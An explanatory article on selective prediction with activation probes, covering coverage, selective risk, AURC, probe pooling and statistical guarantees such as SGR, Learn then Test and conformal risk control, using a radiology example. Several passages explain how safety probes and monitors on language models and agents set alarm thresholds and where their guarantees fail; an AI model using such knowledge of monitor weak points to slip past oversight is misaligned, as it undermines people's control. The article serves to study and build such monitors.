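# Selective prediction with activation probes: when should an AI system defer to a human?

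## What do selective prediction, activation probes and deferral mean?

Selective prediction is the area of machine learning that studies predictors that can decline to answer. A classifier with this option answers the cases where it is probably right and passes the rest to another decision maker, so it handles fewer cases in exchange for a lower error rate on them. To choose which cases to keep, it needs a score that ranks them by how reliable its answers are. A common choice is the probability the classifier assigns to its top answer. For large language models, the score can also come from an activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the model computes internally on the way to its answer.

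*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the option to reject a case to C.-K. Chow in 1957. Chow's rule rejects a case whenever the probability of the most likely label falls below a cut-off that depends on the penalty for rejecting. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what happens inside a neural network, and researchers later used probes to monitor language models.

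### One medical report

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read radiology reports. For a report on a patient's lower spine, the model has to say whether the opening through which a nerve leaves the spine has narrowed at a given level. The model answers yes. A probe reads the model's internal state at the end of that answer and gives a score of 0.74. This is above the hospital's threshold of 0.70, so the answer goes straight into the record. The next report scores 0.58, so a clinician reads it instead. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) describes a similar system for spinal reports, which also gives the clinician the model's reasons for and against the diagnosis.

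Deferral means handing a case to another decision maker, and includes what engineers often call escalation. The expert is whoever decides the deferred cases, and can be a machine. For example, *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to pass hard questions to a stronger one. An overseer is a human expert who is responsible for the deferred cases, like the clinician here.

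A case can deserve deferral because it is ambiguous or because it is unlike the training data, and a single score does not show which reason applies. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls these ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. A report that describes the nerve in hedged terms is ambiguous, and a second reader may hesitate over it too. A report in a format absent from the training data is novel, though a clinician may find it easy.

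### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The function f is the predictor. The function g equals 1 on a case x if the system keeps its answer and 0 if it declines. Usually g just compares a confidence score with a threshold. Two quantities then describe the system:

coverage = E[g(x)]

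selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here y is the true label, E is the average over all the cases the system will meet, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself. The numerator of the selective risk is the share of all cases that the system decides wrongly, and dividing it by coverage gives the error rate among the cases the system decides. Selective risk excludes deferred cases, so it doesn't count the clinician's mistakes.

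The table lists ten invented reports in order of the probe's score. The last two columns give coverage and selective risk when the threshold equals each row's score.

| Rank | Score | Model's answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | 10% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 3 | 0.93 | right | 30% | 0/3 = 0% |
| 4 | 0.90 | wrong | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
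| 5 | 0.86 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 1/7 = 14% |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 9 | 0.58 | right | 90% | 2/9 = 22% |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 = 30% |

At the hospital's threshold of 0.70, the system keeps seven reports and gets one wrong, a selective risk of 14%, compared with 30% without deferral. Raising the threshold to 0.90 increases the risk to 25%, because the system keeps only four reports and one of them is the confident mistake at rank 4. At 0.93 it keeps three reports and makes no errors, but three are far too few to show that the true risk is near zero. In practice, an operator chooses the threshold using a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used in training. Some procedures for choosing it keep the selective risk under a target with high probability, provided that future cases resemble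 the calibration cases. A common form of this assumption is that the future and calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order.

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes AURC as the average of the selective risks at every rank, which is 0.153 for the ten reports. If the three errors had been at the bottom of the list, it would have been 0.065. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that a score with no information about errors gives, on average, a flat curve at the overall error rate, so the baseline AURC here is 0.30.

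Confident mistakes contribute most to this number. The error at rank 4 is kept at seven of the ten thresholds, including those where few other cases remain to dilute it, and it accounts for 72% of the area. Papers also calculate the area differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides by the width of the range they span. This gives 0.154 for the ten reports, or 0.138 without the division. A difference of that size between two papers may therefore come only from how they calculate the area.

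### What a probe reads

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, which the next layer takes as input. These lists are called the model's activations, or hidden states. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, each list has 8,192 numbers.

The model computes its activations anyway to produce text, so a probe adds very little work. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one of its probes needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while asking Llama-3.3-70B to judge the text takes about 140 billion. The probes read the activations at layer 31, picked by cross-validation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026),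 which informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models, also uses a layer from the middle of the model.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of the activation h by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns a sum of 0 into 0.5, 2 into 0.88 and −2 into 0.12. To train the probe, researchers collect activations with known labels and adjust w and b until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible, usually without changing the large model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe of this kind, at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

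A powerful classifier might learn to solve the task on its own. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a linear probe because it is better suited to reading what the state already encodes. An even simpler method skips the fitting and sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones.

A report has hundreds of tokens, each with its own activation, and the probe has to pool these activations into one score. For example, a text of four tokens might have weighted sums of −2, −1, 4 and −1, with the constant at zero.

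| Pooling | Rule | Pooled score | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average over all tokens | 0 | 0.50 |
| Last token | the final token only | −1 | 0.27 |
| Maximum | the highest-scoring token only | 4 | 0.98 |
| Learned attention | average with trained weights, here 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.92 |

In attention pooling, the probe has a second trained vector, and multiplying it with each activation determines how much that token counts. The same text thus scores anywhere from 0.27 to 0.98 depending on the pooling method, and the best method depends on where the evidence lies in the text. When McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect high-stakes conversations, attention and mean pooling were among their best methods and the last token did consistently badly, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. Kramár and colleagues looked for requests for help with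 cyberattacks, sometimes inside very long inputs. Attention pooling raised too many false alarms there, so they proposed a version of maximum pooling, which also keeps a short harmful passage from being averaged away. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on deception, high stakes and flattery within one model and found that none was consistently best.

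### Predicting a mistake and detecting a danger

Probes built the same way can do two different jobs. A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right. To train one, researchers give the model questions with known answers, grade its responses, and use the grades as labels. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for medical exam questions and sent a person every question on which the probe's score was too low. On the MedQA exam, a probe on the model's state just before it began to answer scored a right answer above a wrong one in 63% of pairs, compared with 83% for a probe on the state at the end of the answer. The researchers had also fine-tuned the model so that its states would carry this signal, which accounts for 12 points of the 83.

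"Right" also needs a definition. Yang and colleagues sample five answers to each question. In mathematics, they count the model as able to solve a question if any of the five is correct. In multiple-choice science, where guessing is easier, they require three. A question with two correct answers out of five would therefore count as solvable in mathematics but not in multiple-choice science. A probe trained on such labels predicts whether the model can solve the question under the chosen rule, not whether the one answer the user sees is correct.

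Selective prediction describes the situation of a correctness probe, where the model's errors are the ones that matter. A wrong answer with a high score counts toward the selective risk, while a right answer with a low score reduces coverage and takes some of the clinician's time but doesn't cause a wrong diagnosis.

A hazard probe detects a dangerous property of an input, an output or a behaviour, whether or not the model's answer is correct. For example, a good correctness probe would give a high score to accurate instructions for breaking into a hospital's network, while a good hazard probe should flag them. The errors to limit are now the probe's, not the model's. It can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, as when the probe of McKenzie and colleagues flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit.

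Two rates measure these errors separately. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that do. Both depend on what counts as one case, called the alarm unit. The alarm unit is whatever gets one review when an alarm goes off, which can be a single request, a whole task, or the full trajectory of an agent's actions.

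A hazard probe can be treated as a selective classifier, with the probe itself serving as f. Kramár and colleagues do this with two thresholds. The probe classifies inputs that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and anything in between goes to a larger model. Strong and colleagues similarly use their probe to estimate the probability p that the patient has the disorder. Its confidence is 2|p − 0.5|, which is zero at p = 0.5 and approaches one as p nears 0 or 1. With the probe as f, selective risk measures the probe's own mistakes on the cases it doesn't defer.

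When dangers are rare, though, a probe can have a low selective risk and still miss all of them. If 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a probe that never raises an alarm has full coverage, an error rate of 0.5% and a TPR of zero. A guarantee about hazards therefore has to limit misses directly.

### Ranking and probability

Both kinds of probe are usually reported with an AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. The positive cases are right answers for a correctness probe and harmful cases for a hazard probe. Ties count as half, as in the formula in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026). An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The ten reports contain seven right answers and three wrong ones, so there are 21 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in 16 of them,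 so the AUROC is 0.76.

Which score looks better can depend on whether AUROC or AURC is used to compare them. If the errors in the table move from ranks 4, 8 and 10 to ranks 3, 9 and 10, the AUROC stays at 0.76, but the AURC worsens from 0.153 to 0.174 because the most confident mistake is one place higher.

Neither measure requires the score to be a probability. Squaring all ten scores would leave both measures unchanged, and a threshold of 0.49 would then keep the same reports that 0.70 keeps now. A score is calibrated if it matches the fraction of answers that are right, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Luo and colleagues point out that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good selective prediction. If the probe gave all ten reports a score of 0.70, it would be perfectly calibrated, since seven of the answers are right, but the hospital could only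 keep all the reports or defer them all.

Calibration makes a threshold easier to interpret. If the scores are calibrated, keeping only answers that score 0.8 or above holds their expected error rate to at most 20%. With uncalibrated scores, finding the error rate at a given threshold requires labelled cases. Alkiek and colleagues therefore calibrate their probe after training, using a method that never reverses the order of two cases but can merge neighbouring scores into one value. Their calibrated score takes few distinct values, so a threshold can defer only certain shares of the cases.

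## What do the guarantees of selective prediction promise?

Suppose clinicians at the hospital grade the model's answers on 1,000 radiology reports as a calibration set. At one threshold the system keeps 600 answers, and 6 of those are wrong. The observed selective risk is 1%, but another 1,000 reports would probably give a different figure, and the true rate could well be higher. A guarantee turns a count like this into an upper bound on the error rate in future cases. Guarantees differ in how they allow for an unlucky calibration set and in which error rate they bound.

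### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

The procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), starts from a trained classifier, a confidence score and m labelled cases. The user sets a target r* for the selective risk and a probability δ with which the guarantee may fail. SGR then looks for a threshold that meets the target and keeps as many cases as possible:

1. Sort the m cases by confidence.
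2. Set the threshold at the score of the case in the middle of the list, and keep every case that scores at least as high.
3. Count the errors among the kept cases and compute an upper bound b on the selective risk. This bound may fail with probability δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
4. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold, halfway into the rest of the list. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. After k rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

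With 1,000 cases, k is 10, because halving a list of 1,000 ten times leaves a single case.

The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. If the true error rate among kept cases is b, the probability of seeing e or fewer errors among n of them is

P(e or fewer errors) = Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, e

This probability falls as b rises. SGR takes as its upper bound the b at which the probability equals the allowed failure probability, since a higher error rate would make so few errors even less likely. For 6 errors among 600 kept answers, the formula gives:

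| Assumed true error rate | Chance of 6 or fewer errors in 600 |
|---|---|
| 1.00% | 61% |
| 1.50% | 20% |
| 1.96% | 5% |
| 2.59% | 0.5% |

If the hospital had fixed this one threshold in advance, its 95% upper bound would be 1.96%, which meets a 2% target. SGR tries ten thresholds, so it allows each bound a failure probability of only 0.5%. This raises the bound to 2.59%, above the target. To meet the target with SGR, the hospital could have at most 3 errors among the 600. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the exact binomial tail because no tighter bound exists in this setting. Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, would give 6.0% even for a single threshold.

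Their theorem covers all the thresholds of the search together. Writing Rᵢ for the true selective risk at the threshold of round i and bᵢ for its bound,

Pr(Rᵢ > bᵢ for at least one i = 1, …, k) < δ

The proof begins with one fixed threshold. The calibration cases are independent draws from the distribution of future cases, so those above the threshold are independent draws from the distribution of accepted cases. The prediction for each accepted case is wrong with probability equal to the selective risk, so the number of errors is binomial and the bound fails with probability at most δ/k. This holds for any number of accepted cases. The probability that at least one of the k bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, which is at most δ.

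This argument has a gap because SGR doesn't fix its thresholds in advance. The errors in one round determine where the search goes next, and the kept cases of different rounds overlap. As a result, the errors at the threshold the search reaches may no longer follow a binomial distribution. An operator can close the gap by choosing ten thresholds before looking at the calibration data and computing a bound for each, which keeps the figure at 2.59%. With 1,000 thresholds chosen in advance, roughly as many as the search could reach, the bound would be about 3.7%. The gap may not matter much in practice. In all 38 tests that Geifman and El-Yaniv report, the error on held-out images stayed below the bound.

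The theorem holds for any confidence score. If the score is unrelated to the model's errors, the bounds are still valid, but no threshold brings the risk much below its overall level. SGR then returns a bound above the target, so the operator has to check whether the bound meets the target. The search works best when the risk falls steadily as the threshold rises. The confident mistake at rank 4 among the previous section's ten reports shows that the risk may not fall steadily, and SGR can then miss a threshold with higher coverage. The bound applies to the average risk over all accepted cases, so a selective risk below 2% is compatible with a 10% error rate on one uncommon kind of report.

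### Thresholds as hypotheses

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a threshold as hypothesis testing. The user fixes a list of thresholds in advance. For each one, the null hypothesis is that the risk exceeds the target α, and rejecting that hypothesis certifies the threshold. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the risk were exactly α. For selective classification, this is again the binomial tail, now with α as the error rate. Six errors among 600 answers give a p-value of 0.044 for a 2% target, which is below 0.05 but not below 0.005, in agreement with the bounds above.

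Testing many thresholds increases the chance of certifying one that misses the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for any testing procedure that keeps the probability of even one false rejection at or below δ, every certified threshold meets the target with probability at least 1 − δ simultaneously. The user can therefore pick the certified threshold with the highest coverage, even using the same data as the tests.

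The simplest such procedure is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ equally among the thresholds, as SGR does. Fixed-sequence testing often certifies more thresholds. The user orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. The table applies both procedures to four invented thresholds with a target of 2% and δ = 5%.

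| Answers kept | Wrong | p-value | Bonferroni (level 0.0125) | Fixed sequence (level 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0.018 | fails | passes |
| 400 | 2 | 0.013 | fails | passes |
| 600 | 6 | 0.044 | fails | passes |
| 800 | 14 | 0.37 | fails | fails, so testing stops |

The Bonferroni correction certifies no threshold here, but fixed-sequence testing certifies the one that keeps 600 answers. Each fixed-sequence test can use the full 5% error level because the procedure can't certify any bad threshold without first passing the earliest bad one in the sequence, and the single test of that threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing it by mistake.

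The order matters, though. If the sequence started at a threshold that keeps only 100 answers, the p-value would be 0.13 even without any errors, and testing would stop at once. Passing the test for a 2% target requires at least 149 kept answers, even if none are wrong. In their test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues leave out thresholds that keep fewer than 25 calibration cases.

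Learn then Test doesn't require the risk to fall as the threshold rises, and it can limit several quantities at once. For example, a hospital could limit both the selective risk and the share of deferred reports. The null hypothesis at each threshold would be that at least one of these two quantities exceeds its limit, and the p-value for that hypothesis would be the larger of the two separate p-values.

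### A bound on the expected loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the expected loss on the next case. Their method works for any bounded loss that never increases as the rule becomes stricter. For deferral, the loss can be 1 if the system keeps a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can turn a 1 into a 0, but never a 0 into a 1. With n calibration cases and a target α, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

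(number of cases kept and wrong + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The rule adds 1 to the numerator because it treats the next case as a kept mistake. With 1,000 reports and a target of 2%, the hospital can lower the threshold until 19 of the kept answers are wrong, since 20/1,001 is just under 2%.

To see why this works, suppose the hospital already knew the correct label of the next case. It could then choose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. This threshold doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Since the cases are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is their average loss, which is at most α. The real rule assigns the next case the largest possible loss, so its threshold is at least as high, and a higher threshold can't increase the loss. The rule also isn't much stricter than necessary. For independent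 cases, and under a mild condition on ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), which is 1.8% in this example.

If a stricter rule can increase the loss, the guarantee fails, and the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. The guarantee therefore can't be applied directly to selective risk. One can rewrite a limit of α on selective risk as a limit on an average by giving each kept wrong answer a loss of 1 − α, each kept right answer −α, and each deferred case 0. The average is at most zero exactly when the selective risk is at most α. But deferring a right answer raises its loss from −α to 0, so a stricter rule can increase the loss.

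Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. This doesn't help with selective risk, because every right answer gets deferred at some stricter threshold. Its loss therefore becomes 0 everywhere and no longer offsets the mistakes, so the method would defer everything. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with one that adjusts only the average loss curve. The second repair is less conservative, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite calibration data. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the guarantee to a more general property, stability, which roughly means that leaving one case out of the data has little effect on the risk of the chosen rule. Stability holds automatically when losses never increase as the threshold gets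 stricter.

### On average, or for nearly every calibration set

SGR and Learn then Test limit how often a calibration set leads to a threshold whose true risk is above the target. Conformal risk control limits the average risk, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this average is taken over calibration sets as well as test cases. If half of all calibration sets led to a true risk of 1% and the other half to 3%, the average would meet a 2% target. But a hospital usually draws one calibration set and then uses the threshold for months, so its true risk could be 3% for that whole period.

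The experiments in *Conformal Risk Control* show how often the error rate can exceed its target. In one, a model marks the pixels of polyps in images of the gut, and the target is to miss at most 10% of these pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, with 1,000 calibration images each, the average miss rate was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly normal, about 45% of the splits were above 10%. Part of this spread comes from measuring the rate on only 781 images. On another task with 4,000 calibration images, the average was 9.96% and the standard deviation was 0.52 points, so the overshoots were smaller but about as frequent.

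The stronger guarantee costs coverage. To have 95% confidence that at most 2% of all reports end up as kept mistakes, the hospital could allow only 12 such mistakes among its 1,000 calibration reports, compared with 19 for the average guarantee. (This loss never increases with the threshold, so there's no need to divide the 5% among thresholds.)

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the average and high-probability versions on monitors that raise an alarm when a safety score falls below a threshold. On mathematical problems, both versions kept false alarms under their limits, and the average version caught more of the incorrect solutions. Schirmer and colleagues recommend the high-probability version when a single violation would have serious consequences and there is enough calibration data.

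### Accepted and wrong, or wrong given acceptance

The loss in the conformal example measures the share of all cases in which the system keeps a wrong answer. Dividing this joint error by coverage gives the selective risk, so at 20% coverage, a 5% limit on the joint error allows a selective risk of up to 25%. At 5% coverage, every answer the system keeps could be wrong and the limit would still hold. The gap between joint error and selective risk is largest for cautious systems that defer most of their cases, which people may be most inclined to trust.

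Selective risk, the share of accepted cases that are errors, is easy to confuse with the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control for an AI agent that operates a phone. A second model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, and the system carries out only those that score below a threshold. The formula limits the number of harmful actions carried out as a share of all proposed actions. But the paper says a 1% limit ensures "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", which would be a limit on selective risk. Under the formula's 1% limit, up to 2% of the actions carried out could be harmful if the system carries out half of the proposed actions, and up to 10% if it carries out a tenth.

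A joint limit makes sense for a hospital that can accept a fixed number of mistakes per 100 incoming reports, say 5. A clinician who opens a record and finds an answer that nobody has checked needs to know the selective risk.

In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) also control the share of the model's errors that escape review. If 60 of the 1,000 graded answers are wrong, and the system keeps 6 of those and defers the other 54, that share is 6/60, or 10%.

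| Quantity | Calculation | Value | Methods that limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint error | kept and wrong / all cases | 6/1,000 = 0.6% | conformal risk control |
| Selective risk | kept and wrong / kept cases | 6/600 = 1% | SGR, Learn then Test |
| Escaped share | kept and wrong / all errors | 6/60 = 10% | selective auditing |

If a better model made only 12 errors in total but the same 6 escaped, the escaped share would rise to 50% while the other two stayed the same. For hazards, the escaped share is often the right one to limit. If every request that raises no alarm goes through, and the errors are the harmful requests, the escaped share equals one minus the true positive rate.

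### General losses

A written radiology report can be slightly wrong or dangerously wrong, and a loss of 0 or 1 hides the difference. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, extend the guarantees to any loss between 0 and 1. Their method, SCoRE, can limit the joint loss, where it makes the same decisions as conformal risk control. It can also limit the average loss per kept case in a batch of m new cases:

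E[total loss of the kept cases / number of kept cases]

The ratio counts as zero if the system keeps nothing.

SCoRE gives each new case a non-negative number e, which Bai and Jin call a risk-adjusted e-value. If L is the unknown loss of the case, the expected value of L · e is at most 1, so a high e is evidence of a low loss. For m new cases and a target α, SCoRE finds the largest k such that k cases have an e of at least m/(αk), and keeps those cases. With 100 new reports and a target of 10%, for example, keeping 20 reports requires each to have an e of at least 50, and the threshold falls to 20 if 50 are kept.

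The guarantee has a short proof. For a kept case, e is at least m/(αk), so L is at most (αk/m) · L · e. The average of L over the k kept cases is therefore at most α/m times the sum of L · e over all m cases. Each term in that sum has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected average of L over the kept cases is at most α.

SCoRE computes the e-values from the calibration cases. Among n + 1 exchangeable cases, the new one contributes on average 1/(n + 1) of the total loss from cases scoring below a suitable cut-off. If the new case's loss were known, n + 1 divided by that total would therefore be a valid e when the case scores below the cut-off. Because the loss is unknown, SCoRE computes e for every possible loss from 0 to 1 and uses the smallest.

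This guarantee is also an average over calibration sets and batches. Since empty batches count as zero loss, a system that keeps something in only half of its batches could have an average loss of 2α in those batches.

Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on chest X-ray reports, with a loss that weighs missed and invented findings across 14 categories. With only 100 calibration reports, the average loss over 100 runs stayed close to the target. In simulations with 1,000 calibration cases, thresholds based on Hoeffding-type bounds kept far fewer cases than SCoRE. Part of the difference arises because those bounds provide a stronger guarantee, one meant to hold for nearly every calibration set.

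### Certifying risk and coverage together

A system can meet any limit on its errors by deferring almost everything, so an operator may also want a guarantee on coverage. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) proposes a two-stage method that controls coverage and the risk on accepted cases. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) adds a guarantee on utility, which is the value of the accepted cases minus a penalty for deferring the others. With probability at least 1 − δ, the thresholds its method returns have a selective risk of at most α, a coverage of at least a chosen minimum π, and a utility of at least the certificate's lower bound. If no candidate thresholds qualify, the method reports that the targets are infeasible.

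The method needs three separate datasets: one to train the model and the score, one to choose the candidate thresholds and targets, and one used only for certification. To bound the selective risk, Yu and Liu use the average described earlier, in which kept mistakes count 1 − α, kept correct answers −α and deferred cases 0. At low coverage most of the terms are zero, so their variance is small, and a bound that uses the observed variance can be tighter. Its main safety margin grows as 1/√π, compared with 1/π for a Hoeffding bound. At a minimum coverage of π = 4%, these factors are 5 and 25.

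This generality makes the risk bound looser when grades are right-or-wrong and the calibration set is small. With the 1,000 radiology reports, ten candidate thresholds and δ = 5%, the lowest risk target the method could certify at the 600-answer threshold is about 6.6%, compared with 2.59% for the binomial bound with ten thresholds. The coverage bound is tighter, with a lower limit of about 55%. The method also requires at least 32 · ln(32m/δ)/π certification cases for m candidate thresholds and a minimum coverage of π, so with 1,000 reports the hospital couldn't set a minimum coverage below 28%.

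The gains appear with more data and depend on the task. With 33,000 certification images from ImageNet, the risk bounds were about ten times tighter than those of a comparable valid method, except at the highest coverage. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the method could certify a range of coverage 22 percentage points wider than a Hoeffding bound could. On a third image collection, ADE20K, the Hoeffding bound did better.

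The hospital could also use Learn then Test to get a joint guarantee on risk and coverage. Suppose it had used earlier data to choose the threshold that keeps 600 answers, and tested that threshold first. The p-value is 0.044 for a risk of at most 2% and close to zero for a coverage of at least 50%. The larger p-value is below 0.05, so the hospital could certify both limits with 95% confidence.

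## Do the guarantees hold when the confidence score comes from a probe?

The guarantees hold for a probe's score as long as nobody changes the probe after looking at the calibration labels. Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof uses the confidence score only to separate kept cases from deferred ones, so it applies whether the score is the model's top probability, a probe's output or the length of the report.

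A probe's score is also a fixed function of the report, because the model and the probe both apply fixed calculations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that an activation computed this way can't contain information missing from the text the model has read. A probe can make the information in the text easier to use, but in the proof it is just another formula applied to the report. If the model samples its answers at random, a case consists of a report and a sampled answer, and the hospital must sample the same way during calibration and afterwards.

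*Conformal Alignment* (2024) uses the same freedom to train a predictor of whether a model's output meets some standard, such as accuracy in a radiology report. It then selects the outputs that score above a threshold. On average, a prescribed share of the selected outputs meets the standard, for any model and data distribution.

A certificate covers the complete system that produced the calibration results. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a formal proof checker to decide which mathematical answers to accept, and its certificate covers every step from generating the candidate answers to the final selection. The hospital's system includes the language model, the prompt, the layer, the pooling method, the probe's weights and the threshold. If the hospital changes any of these after calibration, it has a new selective classifier that the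 certificate doesn't cover.

### How probe practice can break the conditions

Training a probe involves choosing a layer and a pooling method, and making that choice on the calibration data can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the hospital trains probes at eight layers with three pooling methods each, and keeps the one that does best on its 1,000 calibration reports. If all 24 probes narrowly missed the 2% target and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5% level could be as high as 71%. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

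*ShiftGuard* (2026), which compares confidence scores for image classifiers, deals with this by counting every combination of scoring method, threshold and calibration-set size as a separate test. With ten thresholds for each of its 24 probes, the hospital would have 240 tests, and its upper bound on the error rate for 6 errors among 600 kept answers would rise from 2.59% to 3.3%. The increase is moderate, but the count has to include the probes that the hospital tried and discarded.

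The hospital could also split its data. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* proves a guarantee for choosing a rule on a development set, then checking it once on the calibration set, without correcting for the number of rules tried. In its experiments, 12 of 20 partitions of the data passed this check. If the hospital chose a probe and a threshold using half of its reports, then found 3 errors among 300 kept answers in the other half, its bound would be 2.56%. That is as good as the bound for ten thresholds on the full set, and it holds even if the hospital tried hundreds of probes on the first half.

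Testing many thresholds without a correction causes the same problem with a single probe. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) treats every distinct calibration score as a candidate threshold, computes an uncorrected binomial bound for each, and states that the result has no finite-sample guarantee. *COIN* (2025), a method for selecting answers to questions, does claim such a guarantee. It accepts answers whose uncertainty is below a threshold, and picks the largest threshold whose upper bound on risk meets the target, on the grounds that risk typically rises with the threshold.

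That wouldn't be enough even if the risk always rose. Every threshold beyond the last good one would still have its own chance of passing by luck, and the method would pick the largest that did. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this by stopping at the first failure. The difference can be large. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, a method for deferring cases, uncorrected thresholds had a violation rate of 43.6%.

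Refitting the probe after calibration changes the scores, so a threshold of 0.70 no longer keeps the same cases. Fine-tuning or compressing the language model can have this effect even if the probe's weights stay the same. But rescaling the scores is sometimes harmless. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compares two ways of turning a score into a calibrated probability. One of them, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve that rises with the score in all of the paper's experiments. This preserves the order of the scores, so the sets of cases that a threshold can keep are the same as before, and the same labelled questions can be used to fit the curve and choose the threshold.

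Isotonic regression fits a rising step function instead, and the labels determine where the steps are. In Shen's experiments, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence values to about 5. An operator who then corrected for only five thresholds would ignore that the labels had already been used to select those five from the original twenty. Shen therefore certifies only with Platt scaling. Correcting for all twenty original values would also solve the problem, because isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases.

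The calibration labels can also be wrong. Clinicians' time is expensive, so the hospital might have a second language model grade the calibration answers. The certificate would then limit how often the kept answers disagree with the grader. If that limit is 2% and the grader is wrong about 3% of the kept answers, up to 5% of them could be wrong. The error rate is most likely to get that high when the two models make the same mistakes, because the grader then approves wrong answers. The hospital still needs clinicians to grade a sample to estimate the grader's error rate.

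Suppose an operator wants a hazard probe to raise an alarm on at most 5% of harmless requests, with 95% confidence, and sets the threshold at the highest score in a sample of harmless requests. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that the sample needs at least 59 independent requests. The true alarm rate can exceed 5% only if all 59 miss the highest-scoring 5% of harmless requests, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Tied scores can change the alarm rate when many requests score exactly at the threshold.

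This calculation applies to requests that score strictly above the threshold. If the software also raises an alarm when a score equals the threshold, and it rounds many harmless scores to 1.00, the alarm rate can be much higher. In earlier records from the paper's experiments, scores equal to the threshold also counted as alarms. This did not affect the reported results, because no test score equaled the threshold.

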